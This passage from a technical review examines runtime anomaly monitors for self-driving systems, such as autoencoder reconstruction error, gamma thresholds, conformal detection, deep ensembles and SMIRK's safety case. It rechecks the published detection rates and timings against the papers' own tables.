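ē = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

Suppose k is 10, ordinary frames have an error of 0.038 and the threshold is 0.065. One frame with an error of 0.10 raises the average only to 0.044, so there is no alarm. If the error rises to 0.08 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the seventh frame, which takes a little over half a second at the simulator's 10 to 12 frames a second.

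To score the predictions, the team divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. If the car crashes at frame 1,000, the 50 frames before the crash (950 to 999) are a reaction period, the time the car would need to respond. Frames 920 to 949 form the "anomalous" window, and the prediction counts only if the monitor raises its alarm there. Earlier windows, such as frames 890 to 919, are "normal", and an alarm in one of them counts as a false alarm. The 60 frames after the crash do not count because the car is still getting back on the road.

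A successful alarm therefore comes roughly four to eight seconds before the crash. An alarm at frame 900, about nine seconds ahead, counts as false even if the storm that causes the crash has already begun.

### The gamma threshold

To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training images. Its density for an error e is

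f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) × e^(α − 1) × exp(−βe)

where α is the shape, β is the rate and Γ is the gamma function. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is √α/β. If F(e) is the share of the distribution below e, the threshold for an accepted false alarm rate ε is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

For the VAE on the DAVE-2 data, the fitted shape is 15 and the rate is 392. The mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is about 0.010. One per cent of this distribution lies above 0.065, so that is the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put the threshold at 0.061, which about 2% of the gamma distribution exceeds. The skew matters because the threshold depends entirely on the upper tail. (Anyone repeating the calculation should note that the paper's fitting formula treats β as a scale, the inverse of a rate. The value 392 makes sense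 only as a rate.)

The team justifies the gamma curve by assuming that the error at each pixel follows a Gaussian, which makes the sum of the squared errors approximately gamma-distributed. But if the pixel errors were independent and equally variable, the curve's shape parameter would be half the number of values in the frame, which is in the thousands. A shape parameter of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent values. The errors evidently rise and fall together, as they would if some stretches of road were harder to reconstruct than others. The curve matches the histogram well, but this is an empirical finding and might not hold for another camera or route.

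The thresholds also lie close together. Accepting 5% false alarms instead of 1% lowers the threshold from 0.065 to 0.056, a change of less than one standard deviation. Accepting only 0.1% raises it to about 0.076. The team reports results for 5% and 1% because at stricter settings the monitor raised hardly any alarms, true or false.

### What the monitor caught

As a baseline, the team used the input check from DeepRoad, a 2018 system for testing driving networks. The check extracts features from each image with a pretrained image classifier, reduces them to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. The original code was unavailable, so the team wrote its own version and gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600.

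The table combines the results for all three steering networks. "Caught" is the share of anomalous windows with an alarm. The false alarm rates are the shares of normal windows with an alarm, first in the training weather and then in altered conditions.

| Method | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, training / altered | Caught, 1% setting | False alarms, training / altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
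| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% / 11.9% | 55.9% | 0.2% / 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% / 10.6% | 59.7% | 0.2% / 5.3% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% / 6.1% | 11.0% | 0.9% / 1.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% / 0.7% | 3.5% | 0% / 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% / 9.7% | 20.9% | 4.0% / 6.3% |

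In altered conditions, the VAE caught 405 of 526 failures (77%) at the 5% setting and raised 1,027 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that preceded a failure, was 28%. At the 1% setting, it caught 56% of failures with a precision of 32%. At the 5% setting, DeepRoad caught fewer than half as many failures as the VAE, with a precision of 12%.

The results table in the SelfOracle paper does not support the introduction, which pairs the 77% detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions. The setting that caught 77% had false alarms in 4.6% of nominal windows, and the setting with false alarms in only 0.2% caught 56%. An hour of driving contains about 1,200 three-second windows, so in good weather the first setting would give about 55 false alarms an hour and the second two or three.

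The convolutional autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.864, which means that a window before a crash usually had a higher error than a normal one. Yet it caught only 3.6% of failures at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting, because nearly all the pre-crash errors were still below the threshold. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Similarly, the LSTM had an AUROC close to the VAE's but caught fewer than 10% of failures.

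The convolutional autoencoder raised fewer false alarms in altered conditions (0.5%) than in the training weather (2.2%), possibly because some of the altered frames were easier to rebuild than sunny ones. That would lower the reconstruction errors while leaving their ranking largely intact. A lower threshold would have caught more crashes, but the designer could only have known to lower it by testing in the altered conditions, which are supposed to be unknown in advance.

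### Six seconds of warning

The SelfOracle team also lengthened the reaction period to see how early the monitor could predict a crash. Performance barely fell even at 60 frames, or about six seconds, which is the basis for the paper's claim that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds in advance.

The researchers warn that this result must be "taken with care". The simulator increased the rain, snow or fog smoothly, so the images before a crash were already abnormal well before the car was in danger. The test shows that reconstruction error can detect worsening weather early, but it provides little evidence about hazards that appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

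The team computed the monitor's alarms from recorded images after the drives, so the test does not show whether a warning would have prevented a crash.

### DeepGuard: acting on the alarm

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, connected a similar monitor to the car's controls. They used the same simulator, the same three steering networks and a gamma threshold at the 5% setting. The car's response depended on the size of the error:

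| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.059 | Wait for the car to recover; above 0.055, warn the driver |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
| 0.069 and above | Also apply the emergency brake, then hand control to the driver |

Hussain and colleagues chose the last boundary because most collisions in their simulations happened above it. Another camera, autoencoder or track would need different values.

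Summed over the three networks, DeepGuard's VAE predicted 511 of 607 failures, or 84%, against an average of 77% for SelfOracle. Their false alarm rates in normal windows under altered conditions were almost the same, at 12.0% for DeepGuard and 11.9% for SelfOracle. The headline comparison of 93% with 77% uses DeepGuard's rate on the Chauffeur network alone. Its rates on DAVE-2 and Epoch were 83% and 80%.

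Even the remaining gap of seven percentage points is weak evidence that DeepGuard is better, because Hussain and colleagues apparently did not run the two monitors on the same data. They recorded their own drives, but their figures for SelfOracle match the ones in the original paper.

The new part is the test of the responses, which prevented 86% to 91% of the predicted failures, depending on the steering network and autoencoder. For the VAE, that is about three-quarters of all failures, predicted or not. This is evidence that the warnings come early enough to be useful, at least at 30 miles an hour on a track without traffic. On a busy road, a false alarm that triggers the emergency brake could itself cause a collision.

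Hussain and colleagues also criticise SelfOracle for starting its "healing" only after a crash. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because in the SelfOracle paper the healing period is a stretch of recording after a crash that does not count towards the scores. The SelfOracle team intended the car to start responding at the alarm, but did not build that response.

### A monitor that ignores the driver

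SelfOracle has no access to the steering network. Its designers consider this an advantage because the monitor works with any steering network without changes to it. The drawback is that one network may drive much worse than another in the same rain, and the monitor cannot account for this difference.

The share of the VAE's alarms that preceded a failure depended partly on how well the car drove. At the 5% setting, the VAE raised 453 alarms in altered conditions when DAVE-2 was driving, 489 with Epoch and 490 with Chauffeur. These numbers are similar because the weather and the tracks were the same. But Chauffeur failed less often, with 121 failures to predict against 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch, so only 20% of the alarms preceded a failure when it drove, compared with about a third for the other two.

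The opposite error is more dangerous. A badly trained network may leave the road in perfect weather, where the images look like the training data. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) designed a monitor for such cases that uses attention maps, a form of saliency map. Each map is the derivative ∂f/∂x of the steering angle f(x) that the network outputs for an image x, averaged over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. Before a failure, some of the attention often moves from the lane edges to the background.

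ThirdEye scores each attention map by its average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, or the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on maps from ordinary driving. The last method still uses reconstruction, but applies it to the network's attention, much as the Yale group did with saliency maps in 2019.

The test used 349 failures of DAVE-2, divided into three groups. The "extreme" group came from SelfOracle's altered conditions, and the "moderate" group had rain, snow or fog without the change in light. The third group came from driving in sunshine with deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2, such as ones trained with wrong labels or a poor learning rate. Both monitors used the 5% setting and had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before the failure.

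Stocco and colleagues summarise the results with the F₃ score, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of failures caught, and gives recall more weight:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

F₃ is 3 / 3.7, or 81%, when precision is 30% and recall is 100%, but only 32% when the two values are swapped.

On average, ThirdEye's best versions scored 85% and SelfOracle 57%. For the faulty networks, they scored 96% and 69%. In one drive with a faulty network, the car missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the track.

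The true gap may be smaller, however. For the extreme group, the results table lists a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F₃ of 33% for SelfOracle, but the F₃ formula gives 68% for that precision and recall. The table's other F₃ scores for SelfOracle in that group are also far below the formula's results. With 68% in place of 33%, SelfOracle's overall average would be about 69%.

SelfOracle still detected many failures of the faulty networks, although the weather and track were familiar. Its recall was 97% one second before the failure, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. A likely reason is that bad steering soon makes the car drift towards the verge, where the camera sees the road from a position that the training laps rarely included. An image monitor can therefore detect a faulty driving network, but only after the fault has begun to move the car off course.

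### Asking several drivers

A monitor's score can also take the steering network into account by measuring that network's uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* compares SelfOracle and ThirdEye with two methods that do this. A deep ensemble is several copies of the steering network, each trained from a different random starting point, and its score is the variance of their steering angles. If five copies output 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they output −10, 0, 12, 5 and −7 degrees, it is 63.6, and the monitor should raise an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, with randomly chosen units switched off each time, and measures the variance of the outputs.

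The study reused the drives from the ThirdEye test but changed the scoring. The recordings had different frame rates, so windows with a fixed number of frames had covered different lengths of time, and the new windows corrected for this. Each method also used the threshold that gave it the best results. The table shows the F₃ scores, in per cent, from both studies.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Faulty networks | Average |
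|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 2022 | 33 | 69 | 69 | 57 |
| ThirdEye, 2022 | 80 | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| SelfOracle, 2024 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye, 2024 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

SelfOracle now came out ahead of ThirdEye overall, although neither method had changed. This is partly because SelfOracle did best at the 1% threshold, which made its alarms more precise, whereas the 2022 study had tested it only at 5%. Which monitor ranks higher evidently depends on the details of the scoring. In both studies, though, ThirdEye was clearly better at detecting faulty networks.

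The ensembles performed better than both SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Five copies of DAVE-2 caught 94% of failures with a precision of 78%. They were also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than a deep ensemble because it has to compute an attention map for every frame. Richter and Roy had chosen an autoencoder for their robot partly because they doubted that comparing trained copies would work on very unfamiliar images. In this simulator, the comparison worked very well, even in the extreme conditions.

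The study chose each method's threshold using the same failures on which it reports results, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. DAVE-2 is also tiny by current standards, at 4.7 megabytes per copy. Running five copies of a large driving network would take far more computing resources, while the autoencoder would need the same amount as before.

The ensemble's success with the faulty networks also bears on the objection to SelfOracle. Its members were newly trained, fault-free copies of DAVE-2, and they apparently scored images recorded while the faulty versions drove. If so, the ensemble had no more access to the workings of the faulty networks than SelfOracle did. Its advantage came from measuring how much its members' steering predictions differed, whereas SelfOracle measures how unusual the image looks.

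### Learning from the driving modules

All these tests used networks that turn an image directly into a steering angle, on tracks without traffic. Many larger systems divide the work into modules that detect other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitor the messages between these modules. They tested the method on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the CARLA driving simulator.

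EvoEye is a small network with about 25,000 parameters. It estimates the risk of a collision in the next three seconds, using the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands from the last five frames (a quarter of a second). Unlike SelfOracle, it learns from recorded crashes. Its first training set had 36 collisions from a highway scenario where other cars cut in and 137 from a junction without traffic signals.

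Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle. The autoencoder's input was the same module messages that EvoEye uses, not camera images, and it was trained only on frames without collisions. The results below are for EvoEye before any further training, with thresholds chosen to give a false alarm rate of 5% on separate validation drives.

| | Highway, autoencoder | Highway, EvoEye | Junction, autoencoder | Junction, EvoEye |
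|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.579 | 0.774 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Dangerous frames caught | 11.1% | 48.9% | 23.4% | 64.8% |

The autoencoder did only slightly better than chance on the highway. A car cutting in is ordinary traffic, and the moments before a collision may closely resemble the many times the same manoeuvre ended safely. Reconstruction error cannot distinguish them, because the autoencoder never learns which situations lead to a crash. The experiment left out the camera images, so it does not show how SelfOracle itself would have performed.

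EvoEye raised an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. At the junction, it raised an alarm in 98 of 99 such drives, with a median of 2.8 seconds. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway drives that ended safely, so its precision for whole highway drives was 37%. The autoencoder raised an alarm in all 50. A false alarm rate of 5% per frame can affect this many drives because a highway drive has more than 400 frames, and a single frame above the threshold is enough for an alarm.

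EvoEye then improves itself by searching for simulated scenarios that resemble those where its predictions were wrong, running them and training on the results. After six hours, it caught 56.4% of dangerous highway frames, up from 48.9%, and 75.0% of those at the junction, up from 64.8%. The same procedure barely changed the autoencoder's F₁ score, which weights precision and recall equally. The score fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the junction.

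### Does a monitor need to look inside?

ThirdEye is based on the idea that a monitor should have access to the driving network's internals. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether such access helps in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. One of their two subjects was VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than two metres on average, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided.

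A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.844. A second monitor, which used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and VAD's planned path, reached 0.900. Adding the internal features to the second monitor did not improve it. For a network that maps lanes, a monitor of the outputs also scored higher than a monitor of the internal features (0.825 versus 0.780).

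These results answer part of the objection to SelfOracle by showing that a monitor can predict failures well without seeing inside the driving network. They also support the rest of the objection. Advani and colleagues tested a pure novelty score, which measured how unusual VAD's front-camera features were compared with the training data, and its AUROC for planning failures was 0.500, the same as chance. The score was a density estimate rather than a reconstruction error, and the test used recorded drives from real cities, without SelfOracle's simulated storms. Still, the result suggests that in everyday traffic the novelty of an image may be no help in predicting whether the plan is bad.

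The monitors that did well there were trained on thousands of frames labelled as failures or successes, and EvoEye needed recorded collisions. An autoencoder needs neither labels nor collisions, so a developer can train one before the car has ever failed.

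## A variational autoencoder guarding emergency braking in CARLA

SelfOracle smooths its errors with a moving average and compares them with a threshold from a fitted gamma distribution. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced both steps with a statistical test that does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. They tested the method at Vanderbilt University on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator, where a wrong distance estimate can lead directly to a collision.

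### The braking system

The simulated car approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away, at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimates the distance to the stopped car from camera images 20 times a second. A second network, trained by trial and error, uses that estimate and the simulated car's speed to set the braking force. The goal is to stop 1 to 3 m short of the stopped car. In one ordinary run, the simulated car started 97.6 m away at 97 km/h and stopped after seven seconds, 2 m short of the stopped car.

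CARLA has a precipitation setting that runs from 0 to 100. The camera network was trained on 8,160 images with settings between 0 and 20, and on new images from that range its distance estimates were off by 0.56 m on average. The rain changes only the camera images, not the road grip, so a crash in heavier rain suggests that the camera network failed. In one run, the setting rose above 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the obstacle.

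### From one frame to an alarm

The monitor is a VAE with 1,024 numbers in its code, trained on the same 8,160 images as the camera network. Cai and Koutsoukos recorded another 2,040 ordinary images for calibration and stored the VAE's error on each.

During a drive, the encoder turns the current frame into a distribution over codes. The monitor draws N codes from it (5, 10 or 20 in the tests), decodes each one and measures the squared error of the rebuilt frame. Each error gets a rank p, the share of calibration images whose error is at least as large. If 20 of the 2,040 calibration images have an equal or larger error, p is 20/2,040, or about 0.01. About one ordinary frame in 100 should get a rank of 0.01 or lower, whatever the distribution of errors. This is the main attraction of the technique, which statisticians call conformal anomaly detection.

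The monitor next combines the N ranks into one number that grows when many of them are small:

M = ∫₀¹ Π (a × pₖ^(a − 1)) da

Here Π multiplies the factors for all N ranks. With a = 0.5, a rank of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5 and a rank of 0.64 contributes a factor of 0.625. The integral averages over all values of a between 0 and 1, so the designer does not have to choose one. With ten ranks, M is about 0.2 if they are all 0.5 and about 180 million if they are all 0.01.

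Because M varies so widely, the monitor uses its logarithm (−1.6 and 19 in these two examples, with natural logarithms). It adds up the values over time in a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The constant δ reduces the total S towards zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. One tested setting was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. At this setting, a frame with ten ranks of 0.01 adds 13 to S, so the alarm comes after 12 such frames, or 0.6 seconds. A frame with ten ranks of 0.5 subtracts 7.6.

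A frame with a larger error than every calibration image has a rank of zero, and the formula for M fails. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adding 1 to both counts, which makes the lowest possible rank 1/2,041 here. With that minimum, the same setting needs at least five frames to raise an alarm, however unusual they are.

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos treated the N ranks of an ordinary frame as independent. Their 2022 paper, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, withdrew that claim because all N rebuilt versions depend on the same input. If the ranks were independent, M would reach 180 million at most once in 180 million ordinary frames. But if all ten rebuilt versions have nearly the same error, M gets that high whenever their shared rank is 0.01 or lower, which happens in about one ordinary frame in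 100. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so high values tend to come in runs. The guarantee for a single rank therefore does not extend to the alarm, whose false alarm rate depends on how the designer tunes δ and τ.

### Two hundred episodes

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches to the stopped car. The precipitation setting started between 0 and 10, then rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame from a random moment onward. It stayed below 20 in 108 approaches, which they counted as ordinary, and passed 20 in the other 92.

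The monitor detected the rain in all 92 episodes at each of six combinations of N, δ and τ. Four combinations produced no false alarms, and the other two produced two each. With N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156, the alarm came on average 18.65 frames, or 0.93 seconds, after the rain left the training range. A car at 97 km/h travels 25 m in that time.

The car probably covers less distance during the delay, since it is already slowing down. The figures for the ordinary run fit steady braking, which would bring the car to about 69 km/h after two seconds. If the rain level passed 20 at that moment, the car would travel another 16 m before the alarm and still have some 35 m left. It would then be moving at 56 km/h, and a hard stop from that speed takes about 15 m on a dry road. But a controller with a wrong distance estimate may have braked too little by then, and the experiment does not show whether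 the car would stop in time, because each simulation ended at the alarm.

Part of the delay also comes from the definition of novelty. A frame with a rain setting of 21 looks much like one with a setting of 19, and the camera network handles both well. The setting rises by at most 9.5 in 19 frames, so a typical alarm came while the rain was still fairly close to the training range.

The perfect scores partly reflect tuning. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 episodes. In the journal version, they note that a designer could choose the values from ordinary data alone, but that novel episodes helped them do better. Small changes in these values can affect the results. With five samples, δ = 5 and τ = 49 gave no errors of either kind, while δ = 6 and τ = 43 missed one of the 92 rainy episodes.

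The lack of false alarms is also based on very little driving. If the seven-second run is typical, 108 ordinary episodes amount to about 13 minutes. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have none in 13 minutes about 5% of the time. The novel episodes all involved the same kind of change, simulated rain, and Kaur and colleagues later found that the detector performed poorly on CARLA recordings in which the camera froze and kept repeating one image.

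Most of the detector's reliability comes from adding up the scores over time. The journal version shows that the values of M for ordinary and rainy frames overlap by about 32%, so an alarm based on single frames would often be wrong. The running total removes nearly all of these errors when the novelty lasts, as rain does, but it delays the alarm for a hazard that appears suddenly.

The 2022 article adds a test on real footage from Ford's research vehicles, in which a network predicts changes in the car's heading. The training drive was in cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges, and the novel episodes came from a sunny residential area. At five of six settings, the monitor made no errors in 50 ordinary and 50 novel episodes of 20 seconds each. At the sixth, it missed one novel episode. Delays were 11 to 14 frames, or 1.5 to 1.9 seconds at this camera's seven frames a second. The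 method can therefore work outside a simulator, although the novel episodes were easy to recognise because weather, light and surroundings all changed together.

### A traffic sign, painted lines and missing distances

In one ordinary episode, the score rose about five seconds into the drive, as the car passed a speed limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct accurately, and fell once the sign was out of view. The total never reached the threshold, but the sign had nothing to do with the distance to the stopped car. Cai and Koutsoukos expect such irrelevant novelties to remain even with more training data.

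A second experiment used paint to mislead a different network, the driving controller that comes with CARLA. The controller had learned from 14 hours of human driving to turn camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Other researchers had found that two black lines on the road could make it follow a false path. Cai and Koutsoukos trained a new VAE on 506 images without such lines and ran 105 attacks on a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the lines. The monitor flagged all 105 drives, but only 69 ended in a crash.

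The other 36 alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar images, since the VAE had never seen the lines, but no crash followed. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a monitor could distinguish these alarms from the ones that preceded crashes using the images alone. They also give no false alarm rate for the same corner without paint, and with so few training images, almost any change to the road might have triggered the monitor. The attackers also didn't know about the monitor, and lines designed to mislead both the controller and the VAE would be a harder test.

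Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) found the opposite failure in a follow-up study of the braking system, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*. They left all images taken 15 to 45 m from the obstacle out of the training set, then tested on complete approaches. The distance estimates were badly wrong in the missing range, yet the reconstruction error raised no alarm in 11 to 14 of 50 episodes, depending on N. The same monitor detected heavy rain in all 50 episodes without a false alarm. A likely explanation is that the training images showed the stopped car both larger and smaller, so the VAE could often reconstruct the sizes in between by interpolation, while the distance network could not convert them into metres.

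Cai and colleagues tried to make the score reflect what the distance network uses. They traced the network's output back to its input, which gives each pixel a relevance r, and weighted the squared errors accordingly:

score = (1 / WHC) × Σ r (x − x′)²

If the distance network ignores a detail, the VAE's failure to rebuild it now adds little to the score. Missed episodes in the missing-distance test fell to two or three out of 50, but three or four of 50 ordinary episodes now caused false alarms, up from none. Near the end of an ordinary approach, the stopped car fills more of the image, so more pixels count as relevant and the score rises.

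The 2022 article uses two other ways of computing relevance. In the rain test, weighting the VAE's errors lengthened the average delay from 18–20 frames to 21–24. Cai and Koutsoukos consider this reasonable, because rain just outside the training range barely affects the distance estimate.

### Deep SVDD and the 50-millisecond limit

In all these experiments except the 2021 follow-up, the Vanderbilt researchers ran a second detector, deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), beside the VAE. This one-class network learns from ordinary data only and does not reconstruct its input. It turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x) and learns to place ordinary images close to a fixed centre c. The novelty score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖².

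Such a network could reach a perfect training score by sending every image to the centre, which would make it useless. To prevent this, the designers remove the constant offsets from its layers and set the centre, c, to the network's average output before this training begins. In the braking system, the network started with the encoder weights from a trained autoencoder.

Deep SVDD has no decoder, so it cannot produce several versions of one frame. The monitor instead computes M from the ranks of the last N frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of M passes a threshold. The table compares the two detectors on the 200 braking episodes. For each N, it shows the setting with the fewest false alarms, or the faster setting where two tied. Neither detector missed a rainy episode. The times are medians on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card.

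| N | VAE, false alarms | VAE, delay | VAE, time per frame | SVDD, false alarms | SVDD, delay | SVDD, time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 108 | 19.8 frames | 18.7 ms | 1 of 108 | 20.9 frames | 2.2 ms |
| 10 | 0 of 108 | 18.7 frames | 37.4 ms | 0 of 108 | 17.8 frames | 2.2 ms |
| 20 | 0 of 108 | 18.5 frames | 75.2 ms | 0 of 108 | 13.3 frames | 2.2 ms |

Reconstructing the image brought no advantage in this experiment. With N = 20, deep SVDD raised its alarm about five frames earlier than the VAE, in which time a car at 97 km/h travels 7 m, and it needed a small fraction of the computing time.

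Cai and Koutsoukos describe both detectors as fast enough for real-time use, with execution times similar to those of the networks they monitor and much shorter than the interval between frames. This is true of deep SVDD, but the VAE's speed depends on how many samples it uses. A new frame arrives every 50 ms, and the VAE can keep up when it uses 5 or 10 samples but not 20, which take one and a half times that long. Even with 10 samples, it takes almost ten times as long as the camera network, which runs in 3.9 ms. Five samples seem the sensible choice, since using more shortened the delay by little more than one frame.

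The time grows in proportion to N because the program runs the VAE once for each sample. It could run the encoder once and decode all the samples together, which would probably be faster on a graphics card. The later papers report somewhat shorter times, but these still leave little time to spare. In the 2022 tests, 20 samples took 65 ms. In the 2021 study, where a single network both reconstructed the image and estimated the distance, 20 samples took 43 ms. Relevance weighting raised that to 48 ms, with a worst case of 55 ms.

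Both detectors are far faster than searching the training images for similar ones. When Cai and Koutsoukos tried such a search, comparing one frame with all 8,160 training images took about two seconds.

### Reading the code instead of the rebuilt image

The detector in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) uses a VAE's code as a novelty signal, without the decoder. In a β-VAE, weighting the divergence by a suitable β above 1 tends to make individual numbers in the code respond to separate features of the scene, such as rain or brightness. An automated search selected β = 1.4 and a code of 30 numbers.

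After training, Ramakrishna and colleagues worked out which number responded to which feature. They compared scenes that differed mainly in rain or mainly in brightness and kept the five numbers whose divergence varied most. The novelty score is the average divergence of these five. The monitor ranks it against 2,000 calibration images, combines the ranks of the last 20 frames and accumulates the result, much as in the braking system. Two of the five numbers also indicate the cause, one for rain and one for brightness.

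The test car drove through a CARLA town at a constant 0.5 metres a second, steered by DAVE-2. The training scenes had rain and brightness settings of up to 50. In the novel scenes, the rain, the brightness or both rose to 60, or the car drove on an unfamiliar stretch of road. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car switched to the simulator's autopilot, which steers with map data instead of the camera.

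The detector reached an F₁ score of 97% across the ordinary scene, the scene with both changes and the new road. The paper also reports a "minimum sensitivity" of 96% for rain and brightness separately. However, it swaps the formulas for precision and recall, which doesn't affect the F₁ score but may change what the 96% means. If the calculation follows the printed formulas, 96% is the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of novel frames that the detector caught.

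On the same scenes, Ramakrishna and colleagues also ran a deep SVDD network and a VAE that used reconstruction error. They measured running times on a single processor core to imitate a small onboard computer.

| Detector | Time per frame | Average delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, five numbers | 74 ms | 12.6 frames | 2.49 GB |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 53 ms | 13 frames | 3.6 GB |
| Deep SVDD | 41 ms | 11 frames | 3.2 GB |

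Leaving out the decoder saved memory but not time. The camera took 13 frames a second, or one every 77 ms, so the β-VAE detector finished with 3 ms to spare. When it used all 30 numbers in the code, it took 379 ms. Each extra number added about 12 ms, which suggests that the ranking and the statistics, rather than the neural network, took most of the time. A more efficient program might change the order of the table.

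The delay of 12.6 frames is about 0.97 seconds, nearly the same as in the braking system. The car was moving at half a metre a second, so it travelled less than 50 cm in that time, but it would have travelled 26 m at 97 km/h.

The β-VAE's advantage is that it can indicate a cause. When only the rain or only the brightness increased, only the matching indicator passed its threshold. A vehicle could use this to choose a response, such as relying on radar in heavy rain. On the unfamiliar road, neither indicator should have responded, but the reported precision there was only 46%. The method also needs training scenes with known values for each feature, which simulators provide but real recordings usually do not.

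Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a small first test on real images from nuImages, a collection of annotated street scenes. They trained on scenes that contained both pedestrians and traffic, then tested on 70 images that contained only one of the two. The detector flagged 65 of them and raised no alarm on 30 ordinary images. It missed the first five while its total was still building up, a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images a second.

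## SMIRK: an autoencoder inside a pedestrian-braking safety case

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians in which an alarm from the autoencoder stops the car from braking, whereas in the systems described so far an alarm makes the vehicle slow down, stop or hand over control. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Swedish team from industry and research built it. The team also published the code, the data and a safety case for the machine-learning part. SMIRK exists only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

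### The claim that rests on the autoencoder

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) defines a safety case as the argument that a system's safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows it meets them. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 documents and other items, such as requirements, data sets and test results. The argument forms a tree in which narrower claims support each broad claim and evidence supports the narrowest ones.

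SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into an "if" part, which requires the system to recognise pedestrians using a detection network, and an "only if" part, which requires it to reject input that does not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The autoencoder is the main support for the second part. It also supports a later claim that SMIRK responds acceptably to faulty input during operation. The team defines the acceptable response as not braking and leaving control to the driver.

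The safety argument applies only within a narrow operational design domain: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

### From radar contact to the brakes

Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres a second and its radar detects a stationary object ahead. At 40 metres, the car is four seconds from a collision. Once the time to collision falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an object-detection network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. If YOLOv5 draws no box, the car does not brake.

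If there is a box, the autoencoder compresses the input to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it, and the monitor compares the mean squared error with a threshold of 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of about 0.063 in every pixel value would reach that threshold. When the error is above the threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. When it is below, SMIRK checks the detection against simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and brakes with full force if it passes. In the system tests, the median processing time was 22 milliseconds per image and the maximum was 52, within the 100 milliseconds between images.

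### The detected box, not the whole frame

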